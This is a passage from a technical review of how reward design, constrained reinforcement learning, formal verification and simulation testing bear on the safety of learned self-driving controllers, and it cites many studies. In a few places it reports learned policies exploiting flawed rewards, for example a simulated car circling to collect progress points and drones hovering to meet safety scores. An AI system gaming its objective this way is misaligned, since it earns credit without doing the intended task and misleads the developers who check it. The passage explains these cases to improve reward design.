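| Unsafe shaping | Points for a driving style instead of an outcome | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 papers, arguable in 2 more |
| Preference order | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Indifference point | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | All 9 rewards too lenient |
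| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns points | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes the reward ignores | Passenger comfort, for example |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes the reward counts twice | Collision and repair costs, for example |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the policy behaves | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing weights, time steps or discount | 9 of 10 papers |

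Knox and colleagues' preference check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward published with the CARLA simulator gave 1 point per metre and, by their account, subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashed scored 501 and the parked car scored 0. The reward for CIRL, a 2018 system, gave 60 points every tenth of a second for driving at 60 km/h and subtracted 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so less than two tenths of a second of driving at that speed offset the penalty. One of the seven rewards that failed the check came from a racing game, where real-world safety is not the standard.

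Passing this check did not make a reward strict. One of the two that passed was for crossing an intersection with obstructed views. It gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. A successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time ran out −1. If $p$ is the share of crossings that succeed, driving scores the same as waiting when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p),$$

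which gives $p \approx 0.835$. Under this reward, a policy that crashes on one crossing in six does as well as one that never moves. Over a 20-metre crossing, that comes to one collision every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards came to one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that even this would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver has.

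These figures describe rewards, not trained policies. All nine rewards score a completed drive above a crash, so a policy that could drive perfectly would still do so. The small penalty for crashing matters when the policy can't drive perfectly, such as in fog, when a sensible person might not set out. The calculations also depend on estimated speeds and route lengths and leave out discounting, although Knox and colleagues do not expect other assumptions to change the overall result.

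Developers have a practical reason to keep the collision penalty low. Early in training almost every drive ends in a crash, and a large penalty can teach the policy to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the driving improves. Developers who begin with imitation learning, as CLEAR's did, are well placed to do this.

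Reward shaping adds points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. It speeds up learning, but a shaping penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Progress is also hard to score, because if points rise evenly with distance, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

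Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term of the reward in money, which at least makes the trade-offs explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a passenger's time were worth $20 an hour, saving one minute would justify an added risk of death of about one in 35 million.

### Discounting the future

The discount factor gives rewards and penalties less weight the further ahead they lie. At ten decisions a second and a discount of 0.99, an event ten seconds ahead keeps $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of its weight, and an event 60 seconds ahead keeps about 0.2 per cent. A collision penalty of 1,000 points therefore counts for only 2.4 points when the collision is a minute away, the same as 2.4 metres of immediate progress. Training then barely penalises a policy for choosing a lane that will leave the car in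 a dangerous merge a minute later.

Discounting applies at each decision, so the effect of a given discount factor depends on how often the policy acts. In one system that Knox and colleagues examined, the policy acted every 0.4 seconds, and an event ten seconds ahead kept 78 per cent of its weight. In another with the same discount factor, the policy acted every two seconds, and the event kept 95 per cent. A developer who doubles the decision rate without adjusting the discount factor halves how far ahead the policy effectively plans.

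Setting the discount to 1 would remove the distortion, but returns over a long drive vary so much that they are hard for the critic to learn. Knox and colleagues therefore treat discounting as an aid to learning, not as part of the definition of good driving, but it still affects the trained policy.

### Removing reward terms one at a time

In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what each part of a reward contributes. Their system plans a path by imitation and uses reinforcement learning to choose one of 13 target speeds, up to 12 m/s. Fixed controllers turn the path and speed into steering, throttle and brake. In training, the system takes camera images from recorded drives and tests each speed in a simulation that tracks positions without rendering images. A prediction network estimates how the surrounding traffic will react.

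The reward subtracts 50 points for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle or crossing a double solid line, and 10 for hitting a traffic cone or crossing a single solid line. Giving the same penalty for hitting a vehicle and crossing a double line is odd if crossing the line is the only way to avoid the vehicle. The reward also adds up to 1 point for progress and subtracts points in proportion to the car's distance from the recorded expert's route.

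The simulation covers two seconds in 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A collision with a vehicle at the last step therefore carries a penalty of about 4 points instead of 30, and a later collision carries none. A car braking firmly at 6 m/s² can stop from 12 m/s in two seconds, but it needs five seconds to stop from 30 m/s. Gao and colleagues tested only low-speed urban driving.

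They trained the system with different combinations of terms and ran each version on ten difficult routes in CARLA.

| Terms in the reward | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from expert only | 53.58 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Distance, collision | 63.54 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Distance, collision, lane lines | 67.26 | 40 | 0.21 |
| Collision, lane lines, progress | 65.66 | 30 | 0.31 |
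| All four | 74.00 | 40 | 0.09 |

Adding the collision term halved the collision rate, and removing the distance term from the full reward more than tripled it. Gao and colleagues explain that the expert's recorded driving includes behaviour that their written rules left out, such as slowing for stop signs.

Each route counts for ten percentage points of the success rate, so small differences mean little. The benefit of the progress term is especially uncertain. The term contributes at most 0.14 points after discounting, yet including it appeared to cut collisions by more than half. Even the best version hit something about once every 1.1 km, though the routes were chosen for their difficulty.

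PerlAD's reward has no comfort term. On the full set of 220 routes, PerlAD succeeded on 57 per cent, against 17 per cent for SparseDrive, Gao and colleagues' imitation-trained baseline. But PerlAD's comfort score was lower, at 22.37 against 48.63. Some imitation-trained systems scored about as badly on comfort, so the missing term may not be the whole explanation.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

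Constrained training lets the developer specify how many collisions are acceptable instead of what each one costs. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps a separate cost $c_t$, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le C,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $J_c$ is the same sum for costs, and $C$ is the limit.

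The Lagrangian method turns this into ordinary training with an adjustable penalty $\lambda$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - C\big).$$

The algorithm drives with the current policy and estimates its average cost. It improves the policy as if the reward were $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and then updates the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - C)\big),$$

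where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the policy crashes more often than the limit allows, $\lambda$ rises and collisions become more expensive. If it crashes less often, $\lambda$ falls. The algorithm repeats these steps until the two settle, and so finds the price that produces the chosen rate.

Discounting also affects the limit. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a collision ten seconds into a run counts as 0.37 of a collision. If every collision happened at that point, a limit of 0.01 would allow 2.7 per cent of runs to end in a collision.

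Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, compared constrained and unconstrained training in simulated traffic. The policies controlled acceleration continuously and, in some scenarios, also chose lane changes. Policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions, collided in an average of 12 per cent of runs across seven test settings. Adding the Lagrangian method reduced the average to 10 per cent. With the team's own method, GTR2L, it was 4 per cent.

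The improvement from the Lagrangian method is small compared with the variation between training runs. The small penalty for a collision may also explain part of the unconstrained result, since in most scenarios the stated reward was 100 points for reaching the goal and minus 1 for a collision.

Hu and colleagues note that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations because the cost signal weakens as violations become rare. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs contain no crash. The algorithm then lowers $\lambda$ even though the policy can still crash.

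### What an average can hide

Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 runs, and one run in 100 takes place in fog. A policy meets this limit exactly if it crashes on every foggy run and on no others. If the car then moves to a place where a fifth of its journeys are foggy, it will crash on 20 of every 100 journeys. The limit holds only for the mixture of conditions in training, which may not match the operational design domain.

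A per-state constraint closes this gap in principle. It requires

$$V_c(s) \le d \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $V_c(s)$ is the expected future cost starting from $s$. In fog $V_c$ would be close to 1, so the policy would fail. The Lagrangian method can be extended with a separate penalty $\lambda(s)$ for each state, usually the output of another network. But training can check only the states the car visits, and the network has to guess the rest. In some states no action meets the limit, as when a child runs out two metres ahead of a moving car. The developer then has to work out which states the car must never enter in the first place.

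GTR2L includes some of this state-by-state treatment. A set of prediction networks estimates the collision risk a few steps ahead, and disagreement between them raises the estimate. Another network widens the margin around nearby vehicles when the predictions are uncertain. GTR2L also sets the penalty for unsafe states by formula, using the lowest and highest reward per step, $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$. Leaving out a small term in $\lambda$, the formula is

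$$c^* = \frac{\bar{r}-\underline{r}}{\gamma^H(1-\gamma)} - \frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A crash penalty can be set high enough that a policy certain to crash within $H$ steps scores no better than the least rewarding safe policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the required penalty is about 11 for ten steps and 173 for a hundred. It guarantees this ranking only when the crash is certain. If a policy has a one per cent chance of crashing, a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh the expected penalty.

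GTR2L's main constraint also limits only an average. It requires a risk score (90 per cent predicted cost, 10 per cent uncertainty) to average no more than 0.5, which is not a collision rate that a safety engineer could defend. During testing, the method also alters actions it predicts to be dangerous, so training alone does not account for the 4 per cent. In one test with traffic lights, a simple rule-based car-follower matched GTR2L's collision rate of 3 per cent. On a longer and more varied route, the rule-based driver's rate was 32 per cent.

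Another approach gives more weight to the worst outcomes. Xu and colleagues name conditional value at risk, or CVaR, as the basis of several such methods. For a cost $Z$, it is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big(\nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

In the fog example, the average cost is 0.01 but the CVaR over the worst one per cent of runs is 1, so the policy would fail a CVaR limit of 0.1. A policy with the same crash rate spread evenly over all weathers would fail too. When the cost only records whether the car crashed, CVaR is the crash rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is the same as setting a stricter limit on the average. A CVaR limit differs from a limit on the average when the cost measures severity, such as impact speed. To protect drivers in fog, the developer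 has to name fog as a condition and set a limit for it.

Weighting the worst runs also makes training noisier, because the worst one per cent of 1,000 runs is only ten runs. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *CRAFT* that rare critical events give little guidance in most situations but account for most of the variation in returns. Their method, which trains policies that choose trajectories, caps how strongly a single disastrous event can change the policy. The cap keeps training stable, but a crash can then affect training less than its penalty in the reward suggests.

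### Exploring with a steering wheel

A training constraint is meant to hold for the final policy, and the policy may violate it many times before training ends. GTR2L averaged 94 collisions during training, compared with 165 for the Lagrangian method and 221 for plain soft actor-critic. In a simulator, these collisions waste only computing time.

Continuous exploration would be especially hazardous on a real car because the random errors add up. The car in the bicycle example travels at 30 m/s with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If training adds a fresh random steering error ten times a second, with a standard deviation of one degree at the road wheels, and nothing corrects the drift, the typical sideways offset after one second is about a metre. The policy would correct some of this drift, but an untrained policy does that badly. Gaussian errors sampled 36,000 times an hour would also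 exceed four degrees about twice an hour.

Exploring with planned paths is safer than exploring with steering commands, because an error in the path does not grow with time as a steering error does. If the agent chooses from a list of manoeuvres, an engineer can remove the dangerous ones before training starts. A safety filter can also block some dangerous trials, whatever form the action takes.

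Offline reinforcement learning avoids exploration by training only on recorded drives. Li and colleagues explain that the method is meant to find a better policy than the one that produced the recordings, but the critic's estimates become unreliable for actions that the recordings don't contain. With continuous actions, almost any improvement means choosing a value that nobody recorded in quite that situation.

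Training in simulation removes the physical danger but does not correct a flawed reward. It may even make the flaw more harmful, because a policy with millions of trials has more chances to find unintended behaviour that scores well. A common example is a vehicle that drives in circles to collect progress points repeatedly. Developers notice this failure quickly, but a policy that leaves slightly too little room for cyclists is much harder to spot.

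### Rewards learned from people's judgements

People find it easier to say which of two drives was better than to choose a weight for jerk. Preference-based methods use such comparisons to fit a reward $R$, commonly by assuming that the probability of someone preferring drive $A$ to drive $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

Reinforcement learning then maximises $R$. This approach can capture things that are awkward to write as rules, such as the fear passengers feel when a car brakes safely but late. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing PerlAD's distance term with a reward model based on human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same aim, but infers the reward from recorded driving.

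The comparisons may still fail to determine how heavily the reward should penalise a crash. Nearly everyone will prefer a drive without a crash, so the data show only that the gap in reward is large. A gap of 10 predicts 99.995 per cent agreement and a gap of 20 predicts almost 100 per cent, which a few thousand comparisons cannot tell apart. Yet the policy would weight a crash roughly twice as heavily in the second case. A recording also shows only what happened, so a risky overtake that succeeded can look like confident driving. Asking people to choose between a certain delay and a small chance of a crash would address this directly, though they may struggle to judge risks of one in a million.

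The choice of people matters too, because passengers may approve of a fast drive that frightened pedestrians. Knox and colleagues list pedestrians, cyclists, residents and regulators among those whose interests a driving reward should reflect, and their priorities may differ by region.

Many methods for learning rewards also adjust only the weights on attributes that a developer has already chosen, so they can't add an outcome the developer left out. A neural network can learn its own attributes, but its reward is harder to inspect for mistakes or deliberate alteration. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one. Their checks still offer a partial test, because an engineer can calculate the learned reward for a crash, a parked car and a completed drive before training any policy on it.

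## Proving limits on a learned controller's behaviour

A good reward and a strict training constraint make dangerous actions rare in the situations that training covered. A proof can rule out a dangerous result for every state in a chosen region, including states that training never reached. An output bound limits the network's output for every input in that region, for example by showing that it never steers more than two degrees near the centre of the lane. A closed-loop proof limits where the car can go when the network drives it for several seconds. Only the closed-loop proof shows that the car stays on the road, but it is much harder to obtain.

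### Bounding the output

Suppose a tiny policy takes in the car's offset from the centre of the lane, $x$, between 0 and 1 metre, and outputs a steering correction in degrees:

$$u = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

Each maximum is a ReLU, a common type of neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. The true output rises to 0.5 degrees and stays there. A verifier that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron calculates that the first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so by subtraction the output lies between −0.5 and 1. The verifier therefore can't prove a limit of 0.8 degrees, although the policy never exceeds it.

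One remedy is to split the input range and bound the output on each piece separately. Splitting it into halves bounds the output between 0 and 1, and splitting it into quarters bounds the output between 0 and 0.75, which proves the limit. Another remedy, linear relaxation, encloses each neuron between two straight lines. Here the second neuron is never below $x-0.5$ and never above $0.5x$, so the output lies between $0.5x$ and 0.5, which gives the exact range without splitting. A Lipschitz constant also bounds the output, but usually loosely, because the bound is calculated as if the response were at its steepest everywhere.

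Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, because halving the range of each of 40 inputs produces about 1.1 trillion regions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In the survey's comparison, tools that combine linear relaxation with clever splitting, such as α,β-CROWN, scaled best.

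All the policies in that comparison chose from a list of actions, which makes a safety property easy to write down. For example, "forward" must never get the highest score when an obstacle is straight ahead. If the policy outputs a steering angle instead, an engineer has to specify which angles are dangerous, which depends on the car's speed and on what the policy does next. In the earlier bicycle example, half a degree of steering was harmless for a moment but took the car to the lane line in 0.8 seconds at 30 m/s.

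### Following the car step by step

Closed-loop reachability computes the reachable set, all the states the vehicle could be in after a given time. The verifier works through a cycle:

1. It starts with a set of states, such as every position within ten centimetres of the centre of the lane at 14 to 15 m/s.
2. It works out every sensor reading those states could produce and bounds the network's output over those readings.
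3. It applies all the resulting commands to a model of the vehicle, which gives the set of states at the next decision and everything the car could pass through on the way.
4. It checks whether any of those states is unsafe. If none is, it repeats the cycle from the new set.

If a new set lies entirely inside the previous one, the car can never leave the previous set, so the proof holds for all future time and the verifier can stop.

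No general algorithm can compute these sets exactly for systems that mix continuous motion with switching. Tools therefore compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain the exact ones. If the larger set includes no collisions, the car will not collide, provided the model is right. If it does include a collision, the car may be unsafe, or the collision may be only a result of the overestimate.

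The excess can grow at every step. Let $x$ be the car's offset in metres, and suppose the policy steers back by half the offset at each decision:

$$x' = x + u, \qquad u = -0.5x, \qquad x \in [-1,1].$$

Substituting gives $x' = 0.5x$, so the true range halves at each step, and after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. But a verifier that handles the network and the vehicle separately adds the range of $x$, −1 to 1, to the range of $u$, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. This includes the case of a car that is a metre to the left and steers further left, which this policy never does. The computed range grows by half at each step and reaches about ±58 metres after ten steps.

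A related problem is that boxes can overestimate the set of possible states. If the true set of offsets and headings is a square turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide, and the next step starts from that larger box. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that early tools for neural controllers used boxes and often lost precision this way.

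### Keeping the link between state and action

A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the lane example, $x = e_1$ and $u = -0.5e_1$ share the same $e_1$, so their sum is $0.5e_1$ and the false growth disappears. A real network's output isn't a linear function of its input, so the tool adds another unknown to cover the approximation error, such as $u = -0.5e_1 + 0.05e_2$. If every step adds an error of that size, the range shrinks towards ±0.1 metres instead of zero, which is still tight enough to show that the car stays in its lane.

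A network of 256 neurons that runs 70 times can add almost 18,000 unknowns to the analysis, one for each neuron at each step. Tools merge old unknowns to save memory, but this loses some of the links the unknowns were meant to keep.

Taylor models handle curves better. They write the present state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error:

$$x_k \in p_k(x_0) + [-\varepsilon_k,\,\varepsilon_k].$$

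This suits a car, whose sideways movement depends on the sine of its heading. But a polynomial of degree four has up to 70 terms when there are four state variables and up to 1,820 when there are twelve, and the tool needs a polynomial for each variable.

Current tools mix these methods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tools in the 2026 ARCH competition, a friendly contest for verifying systems with neural controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries, unlike ordinary zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the vehicle, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals or many-sided shapes, but it treats the controller as reacting continuously, so it leaves out the time between decisions.

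One of the competition's 12 benchmarks is adaptive cruise control. A network with five inputs and five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and then brakes, with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². The tools have to prove that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at 30 m/s. A proof would cover only this braking pattern and starting speeds that vary by 0.2 m/s.

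The ARCH organisers kept the same 12 benchmarks as last year, so a network of this size is still a standard test. Marzari and colleagues write that closed-loop verification of reinforcement-learned policies has no standard benchmarks. The ARCH set partly fills that gap, though some of its networks did not use reinforcement learning. In one benchmark with a simplified car, for example, the network learned to imitate a conventional controller.

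### A verified racing car that still crashed

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained steering controllers, proved limits on their behaviour and ran them on a real vehicle. The vehicle, a small autonomous racing car called the F1/10, used a laser scanner (LiDAR) to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. Ten times a second, the policy turned those distances directly into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle stayed constant, so the policy controlled only the steering.

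The team trained a dozen networks with DDPG and TD3, a later variant of DDPG with two critics. The reward penalised large steering angles, because smoother policies are easier to verify. The car started anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, drove down a corridor at up to about 2.4 m/s and took a right-angle turn. The team used the verifier Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

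Verisig handled networks with two layers of 128 neurons and about 40 laser rays, but the car's scanner produces 1,081 rays. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the verification time. Much of the difficulty came from the scanner model. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, depending on the car's exact position, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

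Rays that run almost parallel to a wall magnify uncertainty about the car's heading. If the car is 0.75 metres from a wall and a ray meets it at 10 degrees, the measured distance is 4.3 metres. At 9 degrees it is 4.8 metres, so an uncertainty of one degree in heading becomes about half a metre in one of the network's inputs.

On the real car, with all reflective surfaces in the corridor covered, the verified controllers drove safely in roughly 90 per cent of runs. They crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered, because metal can deflect a laser ray so that the scanner registers a gap where there is a wall. These faults also caused the crashes in the covered corridor. The proof was sound, but it applied to a scanner without reflections. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the unsafe driving in the simulator by adding the observed fault patterns, but they could not train a policy that coped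 with the faults.

Adding random noise to the sensor model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) applies uniform noise to each of 21 rays on the same kind of car. This noise shifts every distance slightly, whereas a reflection makes part of a wall vanish from the readings. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) comes closer to the real fault by treating reflections as adversarial noise, so the verification has to allow for reflections that occur at a bad moment.

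### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, forbidding the last action before the collision may not fix the controller, because the collision may already be unavoidable. A car that closes on another at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 metres to match the other car's speed. At 8 metres no command prevents the collision, so the repair has to change an earlier decision. Retraining can do this, but it alters the policy everywhere and may introduce new faults.

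*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReachECO, a method that uses a failed proof to find the decision that needs changing. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and output one fixed action for each cell. The verifier pushes sets of states forward until one fails. ReachECO then looks for a different action that would keep that set safe. If it finds none, it goes back a step and looks for an action there that leaves a safe way through every later step.

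Repairs for different failures can conflict, since each cell has only one action. A solver therefore searches for actions that satisfy all the repairs and stay close to the original policy. The verifier then restarts from the earliest step the changes affect. Any controller that ReachECO returns as repaired comes with a proof for the modelled vehicle. The method can also return "unknown", which may mean only that its sets were too coarse or that it tried too few actions.

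Kresse and colleagues tested the method on a cruise-control task with two state variables, the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed. The method repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time.

| Method | Knows which states make a collision unavoidable | Time (s) | Share of policy changed (%) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 | 8 | Yes |
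| Retraining on failures found by a verifier | Yes | 25 | 97 | Yes |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only alternative | No | 19 | 13 | Yes |
| Retraining with STLGym | No | 47 | 41 | No |

The average reward of the five controllers also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repair did not make them safe by worsening their performance. But the car ahead travels at constant speed in this model, so the proof for unlimited time does not cover cases where that car brakes.

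In another test, a simulated car drove 1,000 sampled runs without entering an unsafe state, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO fixed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, several of them in regions that the sampled runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the verifier had raised a false alarm.

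The method is fast partly because the controller's output isn't truly continuous. Within a cell, the action is a single known number, so the verifier has no network output to bound. But the commands come from a finite list and jump at the cell boundaries, so a developer would have to check that the jumps don't cause switching that makes the ride uncomfortable.

### Certificates that cover every future step

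A certificate replaces the long chain of sets with a condition on a single step. One such certificate is a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. In the lane example, $V(x) = x^2$ works because $V(x') = 0.25\,V(x)$, so the car keeps approaching the centre of the lane for as long as it drives.

A barrier certificate $B$ shows that the car never enters an unsafe region, but not that it reaches any target. $B$ is negative in the states where the car may start and positive in unsafe ones, and no step takes it from negative to positive. Suppose the lane line is 0.9 metres from the centre, and the controller brings any car less than 0.9 metres off centre to less than 0.45 metres off centre in one step. Then $B(x) = x^2 - 0.81$ works, where $x$ is the car's distance from the centre in metres. The certificate still holds if wind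 also pushes the car sideways by up to 0.45 metres per step. A stronger gust could invalidate it, so the engineer has to state the largest disturbance in advance.

Such a function is hard to write by hand for a neural policy and a realistic car, so researchers train a second network to serve as $V$ or $B$. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the learned function may violate them elsewhere, either because the samples missed the states where it fails or because the network can't represent a valid certificate. One remedy is to have a solver search for a state that violates a condition, add that state to the training data, and repeat until the solver proves that none is left. Marzari and colleagues observe that this shifts verification to another network instead of removing the need for it. The final proof also needs a model of the car,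 even if training the certificate did not.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates every state from which worst-case disturbances could force a crash. The traditional calculation uses a grid. With 100 points per variable, a model with four variables needs 100 million points, and one with six needs a trillion. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger systems, but the approximation then needs its own proof.

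### Statistical guarantees for an unknown vehicle

All these proofs need equations for the vehicle, or at least firm limits on how it can behave. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn the equations from data instead and measure how wrong they are.

They train a network to predict the next state, then run the actual system from many random starts and record the prediction errors. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a safety margin. With $n$ test runs and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, it sorts the errors and takes the one in position

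$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 900 runs and a miss rate of 10 per cent, that is the 811th smallest. A new run from the same source stays within this margin at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors. The researchers put the margin around the predicted path from each of $N$ new starts and count the number, $m$, whose widened path avoids every unsafe state. The probability that a random run is safe is then at least

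$$\left(\frac{m}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the sample of starts was misleadingly good.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if every start passes, the formula guarantees only that 83 per cent of runs are safe. The true share may be far higher, but a guarantee that allows for one unsafe run in six is of little use to a carmaker. Reducing the square-root term alone to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion starts. With a formula designed for rare events, a few million starts could be enough if nearly all of them passed.

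The theorem also requires the margin to be reliable from every starting state, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The margin could fail only on the hardest starts, much as a policy can meet an average collision limit while crashing whenever there is fog. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and assumes that future starts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. It also assumes that the controller observes the vehicle's full state, which Ma and colleagues name as the main open problem.

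The driving test was small. The car had three state variables, started at 2.4 to 3.6 m/s, and had to stay within 0.7 metres of the lane's centre. The policy had two hidden layers of 12 neurons. Across seven simulated tasks, training with the conformal margins generally produced stronger guarantees than five other safe-learning methods, including a Lagrangian version of PPO. Two of those methods did about as well on some drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to hover on the spot.

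### The distance to a camera-based car

Most of these studies give the number of neurons, from which readers can calculate the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values.

| Network | Input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH cruise-control benchmark | 5 numbers | about 1,800 |
| Racing car of Ivanov and colleagues, largest size verified | about 40 distances | about 22,000 |
| DriveZero's teacher | exact positions of up to 96 road users, map and traffic lights | 5.7 million |
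| NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super | video from up to seven cameras | 34 billion |

Alpamayo 2 Super has about 1.5 million times as many parameters as the racing car's network, and a smaller version for use in a car would still be larger than that network. Tools that bound a network's output have improved a great deal in the seven years since the racing-car result, partly by running on graphics processors, but closed-loop proofs have advanced less. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods that propagate sets of possible states forward in time have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars. Large driving models also tend to use transformers, whose internal operations don't fit the assumptions of many verifiers, and work on proofs for transformers has only begun.

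Even a faster verifier would need a description of every image that the cameras could produce from a given set of states. For a laser scanner in a bare corridor, the possible readings can be calculated from geometry, but even there the scanner model was harder to handle than the network. No comparable formula exists for camera images of a wet street at dusk. One colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million numbers, and a shadow or a dirty lens can change thousands of them at once.

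Having the network output a trajectory partly avoids this problem. An engineer could leave the large network unverified and prove a property of the small tracking controller, for instance that the car stays within 0.3 metres of any planned path whose curvature and speed lie within stated limits. Other software would still have to check each path against the traffic, perhaps by computing reachable sets on board. If the network commands steering and throttle itself, there is no planned path to check, and a closed-loop proof has to include the whole network.

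## What simulation and road testing can show

No current tool can prove that a camera-based car is safe, so developers have to rely on tests. A test covers only the situations the car encounters, but it can include the whole network, real camera images and a real vehicle. Its value depends on whether the scene responds to the car as a real road would, and on how many dangerous situations come up.

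### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

The easiest test to run is open-loop. The tester plays back a recorded human drive and measures how far the policy's output at each moment is from what the human did. The output never moves the car. On the road, a policy that always steers half a degree too far to the left would soon take the car out of its lane. The open-loop test registers only the same small error at each moment, because every recorded frame shows the road from the middle of the lane, where the human kept the car.

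In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car according to the policy's output, so errors can build up. But the other road users often still follow their recorded paths. If the policy drives 1 m/s slower than the human did, a recorded car 15 metres behind will run into it after 15 seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. Testers can ignore collisions from behind, but then they also miss the ones the policy causes by cutting in too closely.

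Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video, where the traffic does not react to the car. In one of its examples, a vehicle suddenly cuts across three lanes of a motorway. In a reactive simulation, the surrounding cars respond when the test car swerves or brakes, so the tester can see whether swerving causes a second collision.

Simulation depends on a model of how people respond, and that model may be wrong. If the simulated drivers always brake promptly for a car that cuts in, cutting in will look safe.

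### Accurate paths and bad driving

In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same models. Two of the models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, take camera images and output a short path for a tracking controller to follow. The closed-loop test used 441 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, rebuilt the scenes in three dimensions so it could produce camera images from wherever the car went.

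Other traffic followed its recorded paths, and the team counted only frontal and side collisions as the policy's fault. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed from a four-metre corridor around the human's path. Otherwise it scored up to 100 per cent for progress. The corridor rule exists because the images become poor further from that path, so the test can't show whether a car that strays that far would recover.

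The team's training method also uses two simulators. A teacher first learns by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator without images, where it commands acceleration and steering directly. The camera-based student then drives in AlpaSim. At each state the student reaches, the software places the teacher in the same position and uses the path it then drives as the student's target. The student therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes, while the teacher does the exploring in the faster simulator.

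| Model and training | Average distance from human path over 3 s (m) | Closed-loop score (%) | Kilometres per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
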